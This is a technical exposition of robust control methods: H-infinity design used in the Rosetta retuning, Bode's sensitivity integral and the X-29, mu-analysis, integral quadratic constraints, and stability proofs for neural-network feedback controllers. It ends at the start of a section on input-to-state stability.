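The engineers calculated the error bound from more than 1000 linear models. Airbus practice is to produce these from a detailed model of the satellite by stepping through the angles of the solar panels and the worst combinations of uncertain mass, inertia and thrust. The engineers then chose a central model and a filter large enough to cover the spread of the others. This is a reasonable way to cover wrong coefficients, but it doesn't cover dynamics missing from the detailed model, since these are missing from all 1000 versions. The low loop gain above the critical frequency gives some protection against missing dynamics, because if the loop gain is below one half, an error that doubles it cannot cause instability, whatever its phase.

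### Retuning Rosetta

Falcoz and colleagues also explain why Airbus used H-infinity design only occasionally before the 2010s. Large models produced controllers that were too large for the on-board computer and hard to shrink without losing performance, and non-specialists struggled with the weights. Structured H-infinity design removes the first two obstacles. The engineer fixes the form of the controller, such as a few simple filters with adjustable coefficients, and an optimizer searches for the coefficients that minimize the norm. This problem is not convex, so the optimizer can stop at a solution that is only locally best. The 1989 conditions, by contrast, determine whether any controller meets a given γ.

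The method's best-known use was on Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe, launched in 2004. ESA (2010) reported a leak that ruled out re-pressurizing the thrusters as planned, which added uncertainty but left "comfortable" margins. Shortly before Rosetta went into hibernation in June 2011, a manoeuvre pushed it off its intended attitude and triggered its safe mode. Engineers found that thruster 9 had lost 7.4% of its efficiency, creating a torque that the existing controller could not compensate for. In March 2014 Airbus computed new coefficients for a controller with five second-order filters per axis. The design assumed 70% of the original thrust, reduced by a further 7.4%, and direction errors of 0.4°. Ground operators uploaded the coefficients in May, just before the braking manoeuvres that brought the probe to its comet.

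Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz write in *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission* that the mission nearly failed and that the operators' own software could not produce an adequate controller. Apkarian and Noll invented the replacement software, so they are not neutral. The 2015 paper claims only that the retuning contributed to the mission's success. It also lists the original 2004 design for Rosetta's orbit control among Airbus's earlier uses of H-infinity methods. If that is correct, the retuning corrected an outdated assumption about the thrusters, and the earlier optimization may have been sound.

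By the time of the Rosetta work, Airbus was already using the structured method regularly and had applied it to controllers for three telecommunications satellites and the Mercury probe BepiColombo. An older tuning tool still refined the results against nonlinear constraints. *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle* (Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues, 2017) lists Rosetta, the French satellite Microscope and piloted flight tests among the method's flown uses. Later research applies the method to reusable rockets. For example, *Robust Control for Reusable Rockets via Structured H-infinity Synthesis* (Sagliano, Tsukamoto and colleagues, 2021) covers the aerodynamic descent.

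### Bode's integral

Some limits apply to every linear controller, however the designer finds it. If the loop gain falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies, as it does in practically all physical systems, then

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles).

For a stable loop transfer function the right side is zero. Frequencies where feedback suppresses disturbances (|S| below 1) contribute negative amounts, so frequencies where it amplifies them must contribute an equal positive amount. In *Respect the Unstable*, the printed version of a 1989 lecture, Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move the dirt but never get rid of it.

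The running example shows how a simplified model can hide this. The loop gain of the nominal model falls only as 1/ω, so the formula does not apply to it, and its integral is −πk. At k = 5 that is −15.7, with disturbances reduced at every frequency. The real plant has two more poles, and its integral is zero for every stabilizing k. The amplification absent from the nominal model appears as the peak of 1.97 in |S|.

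Stein argues that a designer cannot in practice make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over an endless range of frequencies, because real hardware does not follow a precise frequency response over the whole range. He defines the available bandwidth Ωₐ as the highest frequency up to which the loop stays close to its design. Above Ωₐ, the designer can count only on the gain dropping off, so practically all the suppression and amplification must fit below it.

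### The X-29

The X-29 was an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it slightly unstable at supersonic speeds to reduce drag, which made it far more unstable at subsonic speeds. In the foreword to NASA's *Sweeping Forward* (2015), a member of the test programme recalls letters in which technical experts advised against flying it. The aircraft's worst unstable pole was at p = 6 rad/s, so a deviation doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein calculates that flying it by hand would be like balancing a one-foot stick.

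His calculation of what a controller could achieve takes a few lines. Let |S| rise in proportion to frequency until it reaches a value M at Ω₁, stay at M up to Ωₐ, and equal 1 beyond. This spreads the amplification as evenly as possible. The first range contributes Ω₁(ln M − 1) to Bode's integral and the second (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M. Setting the sum equal to πp gives

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

With Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 rad/s, M is 1.73, which Stein rounds to about 1.75. This guarantees a phase margin of only 34°, and the best margin in his more realistic version of the curve was 35°, while the military specification required 45°. To guarantee 45° from this formula, the hardware would have needed about 82 rad/s of available bandwidth, twice what it had.

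Several design teams had worked on the X-29 with modern optimization tools, and according to Stein they recognized the limit only late, after heated arguments about what the others were doing wrong. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification. The tools' mathematics was correct, but if the weights do not reflect where the model becomes unreliable, an optimizer can put the amplification exactly there.

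Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the analysis at NASA with detailed linear models of the X-29. Numerical integration matched Bode's result to every decimal place shown, for three versions of the same loop. Grauer also confirmed Stein's value of 40 rad/s, which Stein had attributed to airframe bending and the flight computer's sampling rate. However, the first bending modes were near 70 rad/s according to the documents, and Grauer found that the limit came from the interaction between the actuators and the control law. For one model, the effective bandwidth Ωₐ was 25 rad/s with the basic loop, 16 after adding sensors and filters, and 40 after adding compensation for their lag. Ωₐ therefore depends partly on the design, although Stein had treated it as a property of the hardware.

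Grauer then tried the formula on the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aircraft. It is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure starts to bend at about half the frequency. Estimates of Ωₐ from the hardware made the aircraft look more robust than its models did. Yet when he computed the gain and phase margins directly at 203 flight conditions, they met requirements that engineers had already lowered for this aircraft. He concludes that the formula is useful for understanding but too imprecise for design, and that engineers should still prefer linearized models, margin calculations and large numbers of simulations. The X-59's pitch controller uses proportional and integral terms whose gains change with flight condition.

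Actuators also limit the control of unstable plants. A control surface can move only so far and so fast, so a large enough disturbance will always overpower the controller, and the loop is only locally stable. In Stein's simulation of the X-29 with rate-limited surfaces, small commands produced an overshoot of about 100%, and commands slightly above a certain size made the aircraft diverge. The Saab Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable, crashed on landing in February 1989 during one of its first test flights. Press reports that Stein cites, written before the official findings, attributed the crash to control laws that became unstable when the surfaces reached their rate limits. Designing for a lower available bandwidth makes such limits less dangerous, but by Bode's integral it also raises the peak of |S|.

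## The structured singular value and mu-synthesis

The small-gain test assumes little about the model error beyond a limit on its size. But a machine with several actuators, sensors and uncertain coefficients has several separate errors, and engineers usually know which part of the machine each one comes from. Testing the errors one at a time ignores their combinations, and lumping them into one bound includes combinations that cannot occur. The structured singular value, written μ (mu), accounts for exactly the combinations that can occur.

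### A spinning satellite

A standard textbook example is a satellite that spins about one axis. Its two states are the rates of rotation about the other two axes, and the spin couples them. MathWorks' *Robust Controller for Spinning Satellite* gives the nominal model as

dx/dt = [0 a; −a 0]x + u, y = [1 a; −a 1]x, with a = 10.

With the controller u = −y, both closed-loop poles are at −1. To find the margins of the first loop, an engineer opens it and leaves the second one closed. The loop transfer function is then 1/s, which has an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. The second loop has the same margins.

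Now suppose the actuators have gains of 1 + ε₁ and 1 + ε₂ instead of exactly 1. The closed-loop polynomial becomes

s² + (2 + ε₁ + ε₂)s + 1 + ε₁ + ε₂ + (1 + a²)ε₁ε₂.

If either error is zero, the last term vanishes and the loop stays stable for any increase in the other gain. With errors of +10% and −10%, the constant is 1 − 101 × 0.01 = 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, so the loop is unstable. Deviations double about every 139 seconds at these errors, and every 0.7 seconds at +20% and −20%.

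A single lumped bound catches this danger. For systems with several loops, the small-gain test uses the largest singular value of T, which is the largest factor by which T stretches any vector. Here T is [1 10; −10 1]/(s + 1), and its largest singular value peaks at √101, or 10.05. The test therefore guarantees stability for errors of up to 1/10.05, or 9.95%. This is the true limit, since errors of +9.95% and −9.95% bring the constant to zero.

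However, the same test can be far too conservative. If the two −a entries in the model are replaced with zeros, the second axis still affects the first, but the first no longer affects the second. The largest singular value of T barely changes, but the closed-loop polynomial becomes (s + 1 + ε₁)(s + 1 + ε₂), which is stable unless an actuator loses all its gain.

| | Satellite | One-way version |
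|---|---|---|
| Gain margin of each loop alone | infinite | infinite |
| Gain errors certified by one lumped bound | below 9.95% | below 9.90% |
| Gain errors the loops tolerate | below 9.95% | below 100% |

The lumped bound also covers errors in which the first command leaks into the second actuator. In the one-way version, a leak of −10% would bring the loop to the edge of instability. This can't happen if the actuators aren't connected to each other, but a bound on overall size doesn't include that information.

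### Blocks and the definition of μ

Engineers collect all the uncertain elements of the loop in one matrix, Δ, and everything known in another, M. In *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, Packard and Doyle (1993) illustrate this with a mass on a spring and damper, where the mass, damping and stiffness coefficients are all uncertain. Δ is then a diagonal matrix with one number for each coefficient, and M contains the nominal values and the size of each tolerance. The off-diagonal entries of Δ are zero because the three errors are separate. The list of blocks along the diagonal is called the block structure. A coefficient that enters the equations several times gives a block with the same number repeated along its diagonal, while unmodeled dynamics that connect several signals give a full block with no zeros.

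John Doyle defined μ in 1982, and Doyle, Wall and Stein (1982), in *Performance and robustness analysis for structured uncertainty*, gave it its full name. With σ̄ for the largest singular value, the definition is

μ(M) = 1 / min{σ̄(Δ) : Δ has the given structure and det(I − MΔ) = 0},

and μ is zero if no such Δ exists. The determinant is zero when signals can circulate between M and Δ without any outside input, which is the boundary of instability. So 1/μ is the size of the smallest error that has the right structure and destabilizes the loop.

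A stable nominal loop stays stable for every stable Δ with the given structure and size at most 1 if and only if μ is below 1 at every frequency. When Δ is a single full block, μ equals σ̄ and this condition becomes the small-gain test. μ peaks at 10.05 for the satellite with two separate actuator errors and at 1 for the one-way version.

### Performance as one more block

Engineers usually want good performance as well as stability. A requirement such as "the weighted sensitivity W_P S must stay below 1" has the same form as the small-gain test. It holds exactly when the loop would remain stable if a fictitious block of size at most 1 fed the weighted error back in as a disturbance. The engineer therefore adds this block to Δ and computes μ for the enlarged structure. Every plant in the uncertainty set meets the requirement if and only if μ is below 1 at every frequency. This follows from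 what Packard and Doyle call the main loop theorem.

For a single loop with relative error bound W, the enlarged μ is simply

|W_P S| + W|T|.

For the example plant with k = 5 and W equal to the exact error size, requiring |S| to stay below 2 for every plant in the set gives W_P = 0.5. Near 13 rad/s the first term is 0.38 and the second is 0.63. Each is well below 1, so the nominal loop meets the requirement and every loop in the set is stable. But their sum is about 1.015, so some plant in the set violates the requirement. The worst plant has a peak |S| of nearly 2.1, compared with 1.97 for the real plant. Reducing k to just under 4.7 brings |S| below 2 for the whole set.

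### Bounds instead of exact values

The definition of μ involves a minimum over infinitely many matrices. Except in simple cases, computers calculate upper and lower bounds on μ rather than its exact value.

The upper bound comes from rescaling signals. Let D be a positive matrix that commutes with every Δ in the structure. For separate scalar errors, D is diagonal, and using it amounts to changing the units in which each signal is measured. A change of units cannot affect stability, so it leaves μ the same, but it does change σ̄. Hence

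μ(M) ≤ σ̄(D^½ M D^−½) for every such D,

and the computer looks for the D that makes the right side smallest. In the one-way version of the satellite, M at zero frequency is [1 10; 0 1] apart from its sign. Rescaling shrinks the 10 towards zero and leaves the ones alone, so the bound falls from 10.1 towards the true value, 1. In the satellite itself, shrinking one 10 enlarges the other, and the best bound stays at 10.05. The search for D is convex, so it cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

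Packard and Doyle show that the upper bound always equals μ if twice the number of repeated blocks plus the number of full blocks is at most three (a single scalar counts as a full block). Otherwise, the upper bound can exceed μ. They give a matrix with four scalar blocks for which the best upper bound is 1 and a numerical search puts μ at about 0.873. With repeated blocks, the ratio of the upper bound to μ can come close to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. In practice, the upper and lower bounds were usually within a few percent of each other, and Honeywell engineers noticed this before anyone had explained it.

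The lower bound comes from searching for a destabilizing Δ. The usual algorithm repeatedly multiplies vectors by M and its transpose, much like the standard method for computing a matrix's largest eigenvalue. According to Packard and Doyle, it works well on real control problems, although it sometimes fails to converge or settles on a value below μ. An upper bound below 1 proves robustness. A lower bound of 1 or more disproves it, and the Δ found is a concrete counterexample. If 1 lies between the two bounds, the test is inconclusive.

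### Real coefficients and computational complexity

The bounds above let each error be a complex number, with a phase as well as a size. That suits unmodeled dynamics, which shift phase, but a mass or a spring constant is real. If the gain of the example plant at k = 5 is uncertain, the loop tolerates an error of only about 70% when the error can have any phase, but an increase of up to 240% when the error is real, because the gain margin is 3.4.

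If the errors are restricted to real numbers, a gain error can destabilize this loop only at zero and 16.1 rad/s, the frequencies where T is real. At every other frequency μ is zero, so an engineer who computes μ on a list of frequencies without 16.1 rad/s will miss the upper gain limit. Packard and Doyle note that, with only real errors, μ can also jump when the model's data change slightly. They consider this a serious objection to its use, because no model is exact. Adding some complex uncertainty removes the jumps under mild conditions, and engineers already have a reason to add it because physical machines always have unmodeled dynamics.

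Adding complex uncertainty doesn't make μ easy to compute, however. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) that deciding whether μ reaches a given value is NP-hard, both for real errors and for mixtures of real and complex ones. Computer scientists don't expect to find an algorithm for any NP-hard problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size. The proof rewrites a known hard problem, maximizing a quadratic function over a box, as a robustness question. The limits of the box become uncertain parameters and the function becomes the performance requirement, so a fast method for μ would also solve the original problem. *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation and related problems* (1998) reaches the same conclusion for complex errors alone.

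These results concern exact answers in the worst case. Braatz and colleagues expect approximate algorithms to work on typical problems. One such method, branch and bound, splits the range of each parameter into pieces and computes bounds for each piece. This narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds but takes more computation. Packard and Doyle reported that the bounds for real and mixed errors were usually accurate enough for engineering, but that in a significant number of cases they were not.

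### D-K iteration

Designing a controller for small μ, or μ-synthesis, means choosing the controller K and the scaling D together. The standard method, D-K iteration, alternates between them:

1. Hold D fixed and use H-infinity synthesis to find the controller that minimizes the peak of the scaled σ̄.
2. Hold K fixed and find the best D at each frequency, then fit a stable transfer function with a stable inverse to these values.
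3. Repeat until the peak stops falling.

Computers can reliably solve each of the first two steps, but solving them in turn may not find the best pair. Packard and Doyle give a small example with constant matrices in which the scaling has two free entries, z₁ and z₂. A suitable controller matrix exists only if z₁ + z₂ > 2 and 1/z₁ + 1/z₂ > 200. These conditions leave two thin, disconnected regions, one with z₁ close to zero and one with z₂ close to zero. A search that starts in one region and moves in small steps never reaches the other, which might contain the better design in a less symmetric problem.

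If D-K iteration ends with a peak below 1, the guarantee is valid regardless of how the controller was found. A controller that meets the specification may still exist even if the iteration ends at 1.2. The controllers can also have many states, because the states of the fitted scalings are added to those of the generalized plant.

An early application was lateral control of the Space Shuttle during re-entry, when the aerodynamic coefficients are poorly known. *Design Examples Using μ-Synthesis* (Doyle, Lenz and Packard, 1986) compared the conventional flight control system with alternatives. The method suits such problems because the equations are familiar and the uncertain parameters appear at known places in them.

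### Sampling instead of proving

Randomized analysis avoids the computational difficulty by solving an easier problem. The engineer assumes a probability distribution for the errors, draws many samples at random, and checks the loop for each one. If the true probability of failure were more than 1%, the chance that N independent samples all succeed would be less than 0.99^N, which drops below 0.001 at N = 688. So if all 688 samples succeed, the engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that the probability of failure is at most 1%. The number of samples doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters, and each check can be a full nonlinear simulation.

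Suppose the satellite's two gain errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −10% and +10%. The unstable combinations then fill two tiny corners of the square of possible errors, with a total probability of about 1 in 40,000. There is therefore about a 98% chance that all 688 samples are stable, even though the worst-case test rejects the same design.

The errors could have the same range but a different distribution. For example, each actuator might come from one of two equally common production batches, one 10% too strong and the other 10% too weak. Half of all satellites would then have one actuator of each kind and be unstable. Or a single fault in the power supply might strengthen one actuator whenever it weakens the other, in which case every satellite with the full error would be unstable. The uniform distribution is reasonable when large errors are no more likely than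 small ones and the errors are independent, but the 688 samples don't test either condition.

Supporters of worst-case analysis object to relying on such assumptions, since there may be no records from which to estimate a distribution for missing dynamics. They can add that a satellite keeps the actuators it was launched with, so a 1% failure probability means about one satellite in a hundred is permanently unstable. Where failure is very serious, 1% is also far too high, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes 6.9 million samples without a failure at the same confidence.

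Supporters of the probabilistic approach reply that the worst case is an assumption too. An engineer who sets the bound at ±10% requires the design to survive every error inside it and ignores every error outside it, usually without evidence for that exact bound. A design rejected because of one combination in 40,000 may be replaced by a slower or heavier one with risks of its own. This argument is strong for manufacturing tolerances, where a company may have measured thousands of parts, but much weaker for unmodeled dynamics. Random samples, like Airbus's 1000 satellite models, leave out dynamics missing from the model, whereas a worst-case test can at least include a complex block to represent them.

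Engineers can combine the two with current software. Bevrani's *Structured Singular Value* (2023) describes MATLAB's function mussv, which returns both bounds on μ and lets the user trade accuracy for speed. JuliaHub's *Robustness analysis of a MIMO system*, a tutorial for the Julia language, works through a design with a μ of 7.33, which means that the loop is certain to stay stable for only about 14% of the modelled uncertainty. Its software locates the peak from the state equations rather than from a list of frequencies. For systems with several loops, MathWorks recommends disk margins, which allow simultaneous changes of gain and phase, over margins computed one loop at a time. Its software also returns the smallest destabilizing error, which the company suggests inserting into a detailed nonlinear simulation. This tests the combination most likely to cause trouble, which random sampling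 could easily miss.

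## Integral quadratic constraints for components without an exact model

The small-gain test and μ describe an uncertain element mainly by a limit on its size, but engineers often know more. A saturating valve follows its command exactly until it reaches its stop, a delay changes the timing of a signal but never its strength, and friction always opposes motion. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) expresses such knowledge as an inequality that the component's input and output satisfy for every input. The engineer replaces the component with this inequality and proves that the system is stable for every component that satisfies it.

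A gain that changes with the signal can destabilize a loop that is stable for every constant gain. Checking a loop with a saturated actuator at every constant gain between 0 and 1 therefore doesn't prove that it is stable. Mark Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that a check of this kind is enough, and Rudolf Kalman made a weaker conjecture in 1957. Both are false, according to *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017), lecture slides from Lund University's engineering faculty.

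### The theorem and its scaling condition

Split the loop into a stable linear part G and a troublesome component Δ, which turns its input v into an output u. With outside signals f and e, the loop is

v = Gu + f, u = Δ(v) + e.

Let hats denote Fourier transforms and a star the conjugate transpose. The component satisfies the IQC defined by a matrix Π(jω), called the multiplier, if

∫ [v̂; û]\* Π(jω) [v̂; û] dω ≥ 0

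for every v of finite energy, with u = Δ(v) and the integral taken over all frequencies. Vladimir Yakubovich used such constraints, and gave them their name, in the 1970s. The general theorem comes from Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, a report whose journal version followed in 1997. If Δ has finite gain, the loop is stable when three conditions hold:

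1. For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τΔ in place of Δ has a unique solution that depends only on past inputs.
2. For every such τ, τΔ satisfies the IQC.
3. For some ε > 0, [G; I]\* Π [G; I] ≤ −εI at every frequency.

Under condition 3, every nonzero signal pair that G can produce violates the inequality that Δ's pairs satisfy, so no nonzero finite-energy signal can circulate without outside input. This argument alone does not rule out instability, because a signal that grows forever has infinite energy.

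The scaling conditions close that gap. The three conditions together give a single limit on the loop's amplification that holds for every τ. At τ = 0 the loop is open and therefore stable. A small-gain argument then extends stability from one value of τ to a slightly larger one. The permitted step is always the same size, so a finite number of steps reaches τ = 1.

With G = 1/(s+1) and a component that triples its input, the loop obeys dv/dt = −v + 3v = 2v and is unstable. The component satisfies the constraint "u lies between 2v and 10v", whose multiplier is [−40 12; 12 −2]. Condition 3 holds because its expression equals −2 − 16/(1 + ω²), which is negative at every frequency. Only condition 2 fails, because at τ = 1/2 the component's gain is 1.5, below the lower limit of 2. As τ rises from zero, the loop becomes unstable when the scaled gain passes 1, which is outside the constraint's range.

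Condition 2 often needs no separate check. If the upper left block of Π is never negative and the lower right block is never positive, a component that satisfies the IQC at τ = 1 also satisfies it at every smaller τ.

### Choosing a multiplier

With Π = [1 0; 0 −1], the constraint requires the output's energy not to exceed the input's, and condition 3 becomes |G| < 1, which gives the small-gain theorem. With Π = [0 1; 1 0], the constraint is ∫ v(t)u(t) dt ≥ 0, which defines a passive component. If v is a velocity and u the opposing friction force, the integral is the energy that friction removes. Condition 3 then requires the real part of G to be negative, and Megretski and Rantzer add small terms to Π so that G can fall to zero at high frequencies. Those terms require Δ to have finite gain, which idealized dry friction lacks because its force jumps to full value as soon as motion starts.

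| Component | Multiplier Π | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stable linear error with gain at most γ | [γ²x 0; 0 −x] | any bounded x(ω) ≥ 0 |
| Function between the lines αv and βv (a sector) | [−2αβ α+β; α+β −2] | none |
| Odd function with slope between 0 and β (Zames-Falb) | [0 1+H; 1+H\* −(2 + 2 Re H)/β] | any filter H whose impulse response has absolute integral at most 1 |

The free function x(ω) in the first row plays the same role as the scaling D in the calculation of μ. George Zames and Peter Falb published the Zames-Falb multipliers in 1968. These multipliers rely on the fact that the output of an increasing odd function correlates at least as strongly with the input at the same moment as with the input at any other moment. The filter H mixes in time-shifted signals, and because their total weight is at most 1, the integral cannot become negative.

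The engineer writes a delay of at most θ₀ seconds as 1 plus an error. The error is at most 2 sin(ωθ₀/2) in size up to ω = π/θ₀, and at most 2 above that, so the first row applies with a gain limit that varies with frequency.

When a component satisfies several IQCs, it also satisfies any sum of them with nonnegative weights. Each added constraint excludes some components that the guarantee would otherwise have to cover. Megretski and Rantzer note that if no choice of weights meets condition 3, some bounded operator satisfies every constraint and still destabilizes the loop, much as when a small-gain test fails.

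### A saturating actuator on the example plant

Suppose the actuator in Rohrs and colleagues' plant can deliver at most 1 unit in either direction. If the desired value is zero, then v = −ky and u = sat(v), where sat(v) equals v between −1 and 1 and stays at the nearer limit outside that range. Since y = Pu, where P is the plant, G = −kP.

Saturation has a gain of 1 and P has a peak gain of 2, so the small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for k < 0.5. Saturation also lies in the sector from 0 to 1. With the multiplier for that sector, condition 3 becomes Re P(jω) > −1/k, which is the circle criterion. The real part of P reaches its minimum of −0.158 near 6.1 rad/s, so this test guarantees stability for k < 6.34.

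Vasile Popov's criterion adds the fact that saturation has no memory. Over any run in which v starts and ends at zero, the integral of (dv/dt) sat(v) is zero, so the engineer can add any multiple q of it. The condition becomes

Re[(1 + jωq)P(jω)] > −1/k for some q.

With q = 31/259, or about 0.12, this holds for every k below 17.03. This limit is exact because at higher gains small signals never reach the stops, so the loop is unstable, as it was without saturation.

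Popov's criterion is not always exact. Megretski and Rantzer work through the plant s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1), which is stable under linear feedback for every positive k:

| Constraint on the saturation | Example plant | Plant of Megretski and Rantzer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at most 1 | k < 0.50 | k < 1.37 |
| Sector from 0 to 1 | k < 6.34 | k < 8.12 |
| Sector plus Popov | k < 17.03 | k < 8.90 |
| Zames-Falb | not needed | every positive k |

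For their plant, the filter H = −1/(s+1) gives the last entry. A slightly smaller filter makes the inequality strict at zero frequency. A designer who knew only the sector would have rejected every gain above 8.12, although they are all safe.

A better description of the actuator does not correct errors elsewhere in the model. The nominal model's frequency response never has a negative real part, so the circle criterion certifies the loop as stable for every positive k, including k = 20, which destabilizes the real loop. Saturation limits the resulting oscillation but does not stop it.

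### From a frequency inequality to a semidefinite program

Condition 3 is an inequality at infinitely many frequencies. The Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma replaces it with a single matrix inequality. Write G and the filters in Π as one linear system with matrices A and B. For a weighted sum of multipliers, condition 3 holds if and only if some symmetric matrix P satisfies

[PA + AᵀP PB; BᵀP 0] + x₁M₁ + x₂M₂ + … < 0,

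where "< 0" means that all eigenvalues are negative. (P is now a matrix of unknowns, no longer the plant.) Each Mᵢ is a known matrix computed from a multiplier, and each xᵢ is its weight. The unknowns P and xᵢ enter linearly, so finding them is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which reliable algorithms exist.

The nominal model with a saturating actuator is small enough to solve by hand. Here dx/dt = −x + 2u and v = −kx, and the unknown matrix is a single number p. With the sector multiplier [0 1; 1 −2], the inequality is

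[−2p 2p − k; 2p − k −2] < 0.

The matrix inequality holds if 4p > (2p − k)², and p = k/2 works for every positive k. The solution also provides a Lyapunov function, V = px², which decreases along every trajectory and so proves stability. The matrix's quadratic form in x and u equals dV/dt + 2u(v − u), and the inequality makes this sum negative whenever x is nonzero. Saturation makes u(v − u) nonnegative, so dV/dt must be negative. For the full example plant, P is a 3 × 3 matrix with six unknowns. With the sector constraint alone, a solver finds a solution at k = 6 and none at k = 7.

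Control engineers call an IQC hard if it holds when the integral over time is stopped at any moment, and soft if it holds only over infinite time. In *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, Seiler, Packard and Balas note that Megretski and Rantzer's theorem proves stability over every finite time from constraints that may be soft. With soft constraints, the function V need not be positive or decrease steadily. Whether a constraint is hard or soft matters when a proof also has to show that a trajectory never leaves a given region.

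### Loops with neural-network controllers

A feedforward neural network alternates matrix multiplications with scalar functions such as tanh. The multiplications are linear, so they can go into G with the plant, while the scalar functions go into Δ. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) applies this split to two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons.

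The tanh function lies in the sector from 0 to 1, which is often too loose for a proof. If a neuron's input stays within ±0.6, the sector narrows to between 0.895 and 1. Yin and colleagues assume such a range for the first layer and compute the resulting ranges for the second. Another matrix inequality keeps an ellipsoid of states inside the region where the assumed range holds. Since V decreases, a trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid never leaves it, so the assumption remains true. The ellipsoid is therefore part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to rest.

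The first example is an inverted pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a motor limited to 0.7 N·m. The certified region lies within 0.73 radians (42°) of upright. It could not include all angles under any controller, because beyond about 72° gravity exceeds the motor's torque and a pendulum released from rest must fall.

In the second example, a car travels at 28 m/s, and its state consists of its distance from the lane edge, its heading error and the rates of change of both. Yin and colleagues allow the steering any stable linear error of up to 10%. They solved the problem with sector constraints alone, then with an added "off-by-one" constraint, a Zames-Falb multiplier that links each neuron's values at successive time steps. The added constraint raised det(P⁻¹) for the certified ellipsoid from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square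 root of this determinant, so the region grew by about 85%. Yin and colleagues treat the volume as proportional to the determinant itself. With the added constraint, the largest first-layer range for which a proof exists also rose, from ±0.67 to ±1.4.

They report no solving times, but they warn that the off-by-one constraint lengthens the computation. The constraint adds one state per neuron, so for the car, P grows from a 4 × 4 matrix with 10 unknowns to a 68 × 68 matrix with 2346, not counting any states for the steering error. A general-purpose solver that stores a square table with one row per unknown needs about 44 megabytes for this. For ten layers of 256 neurons, the table would take about 86 terabytes.

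Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, reduce the program so that the size of its matrix inequalities depends on the widths of the last two layers, not on the network's depth. For the ten-layer network, the size depends on 512 neurons instead of 2560. A separate, cheaper calculation bounds how strongly the earlier layers can amplify a change in their input. The method also allows delays, unmodeled dynamics and other errors described by IQCs in the loop. The guarantee concerns the distance between two trajectories, because a network with bias terms may have no resting point at zero, but they give a counterexample in which trajectories approach one another without converging to a common point. In the abstract, they claim the best bounds so far for large networks.

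Other recent work derives sharper constraints for ReLU, the function max(0, v), which satisfies tighter inequalities than a general function with slope between 0 and 1. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives hard IQCs for a single ReLU and leaves whole layers to future work. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) gives a constraint for layers and applies it to recurrent networks.

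Some methods avoid large semidefinite programs by restricting the plant. Montazeri Hedesh, Wafi and Siami (2025), in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems*, consider systems whose states, such as chemical concentrations, can never become negative. A version of Aizerman's conjecture is true for these systems, so it is enough to check two matrices built from the network's sector limits. They report larger certified regions and less computation than with an earlier IQC method. One of their two methods finds the region by testing sampled points on the boundary of an ellipsoid, so the points in between remain unproved unless the engineer adds a further argument.

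Bound propagation, a third approach, computes guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses it to check that a learned Lyapunov function decreases wherever its value lies between two levels, c₁ and c₂. The states near the resting point, where the value is below c₁, need a separate proof.

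Designing a controller is harder than checking one. For a fixed controller, the conditions in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) are linear matrix inequalities, but searching for the controller and the Lyapunov function together is a nonconvex problem. *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) proposes solving fewer semidefinite programs by first training the network at individual points and enforcing the matrix inequality only in a second stage.

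### Proved constraints and assumed constraints

The constraints on tanh and ReLU follow from their formulas, but the 10% limit on the steering error is an assumption about the physical steering system. If the real steering responds with a first-order lag of 0.1 seconds, its relative error exceeds 10% at every frequency above about 1 rad/s, so the certificate does not apply to that car. The proof also assumes a straight road, although the controller's training included bends with a radius of 200 m.

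Even the sector constraint on saturation may be false for a real actuator, because it requires that the output never have the opposite sign to the command. When the command switches from right to left, a rate-limited actuator can still be pushing right. Rate limiting occurred in several of the flight accidents that control engineers study, and a proof based on simple saturation does not cover it.

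Megretski and Rantzer describe checking an IQC as a virtual experiment, in which a filter processes the component's input and output and a meter compares the energies of two resulting signals. An engineer could run a similar experiment on a real actuator. As with any uncertainty set, such experiments can refute the constraint but not prove it.

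## Input-to-state stability and robust Lyapunov functions

An integral quadratic constraint describes one troublesome component, and the rest of the loop has to be linear. The main equations of a robot arm or a sharply turning aircraft are nonlinear, so control engineers mostly use Lyapunov functions for such systems. Aleksandr Lyapunov published the method in 1892.

A Lyapunov function V gives each state x a number, much as energy does. It is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far from the resting point, and falls along every trajectory. An engineer who finds such a function can conclude, without solving the equations, that the system returns to rest from every starting state. For dx/dt = −x³, the function V = x²/2 works because dV/dt = x · dx/dt = −x⁴, which is negative unless x = 0.

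Control theorists call this property global asymptotic stability. An equivalent definition requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t),

where the function β increases with the size of the starting state and falls to zero over time. It limits both how far the state can overshoot and how long it takes to return.

### A fading disturbance and a growing state

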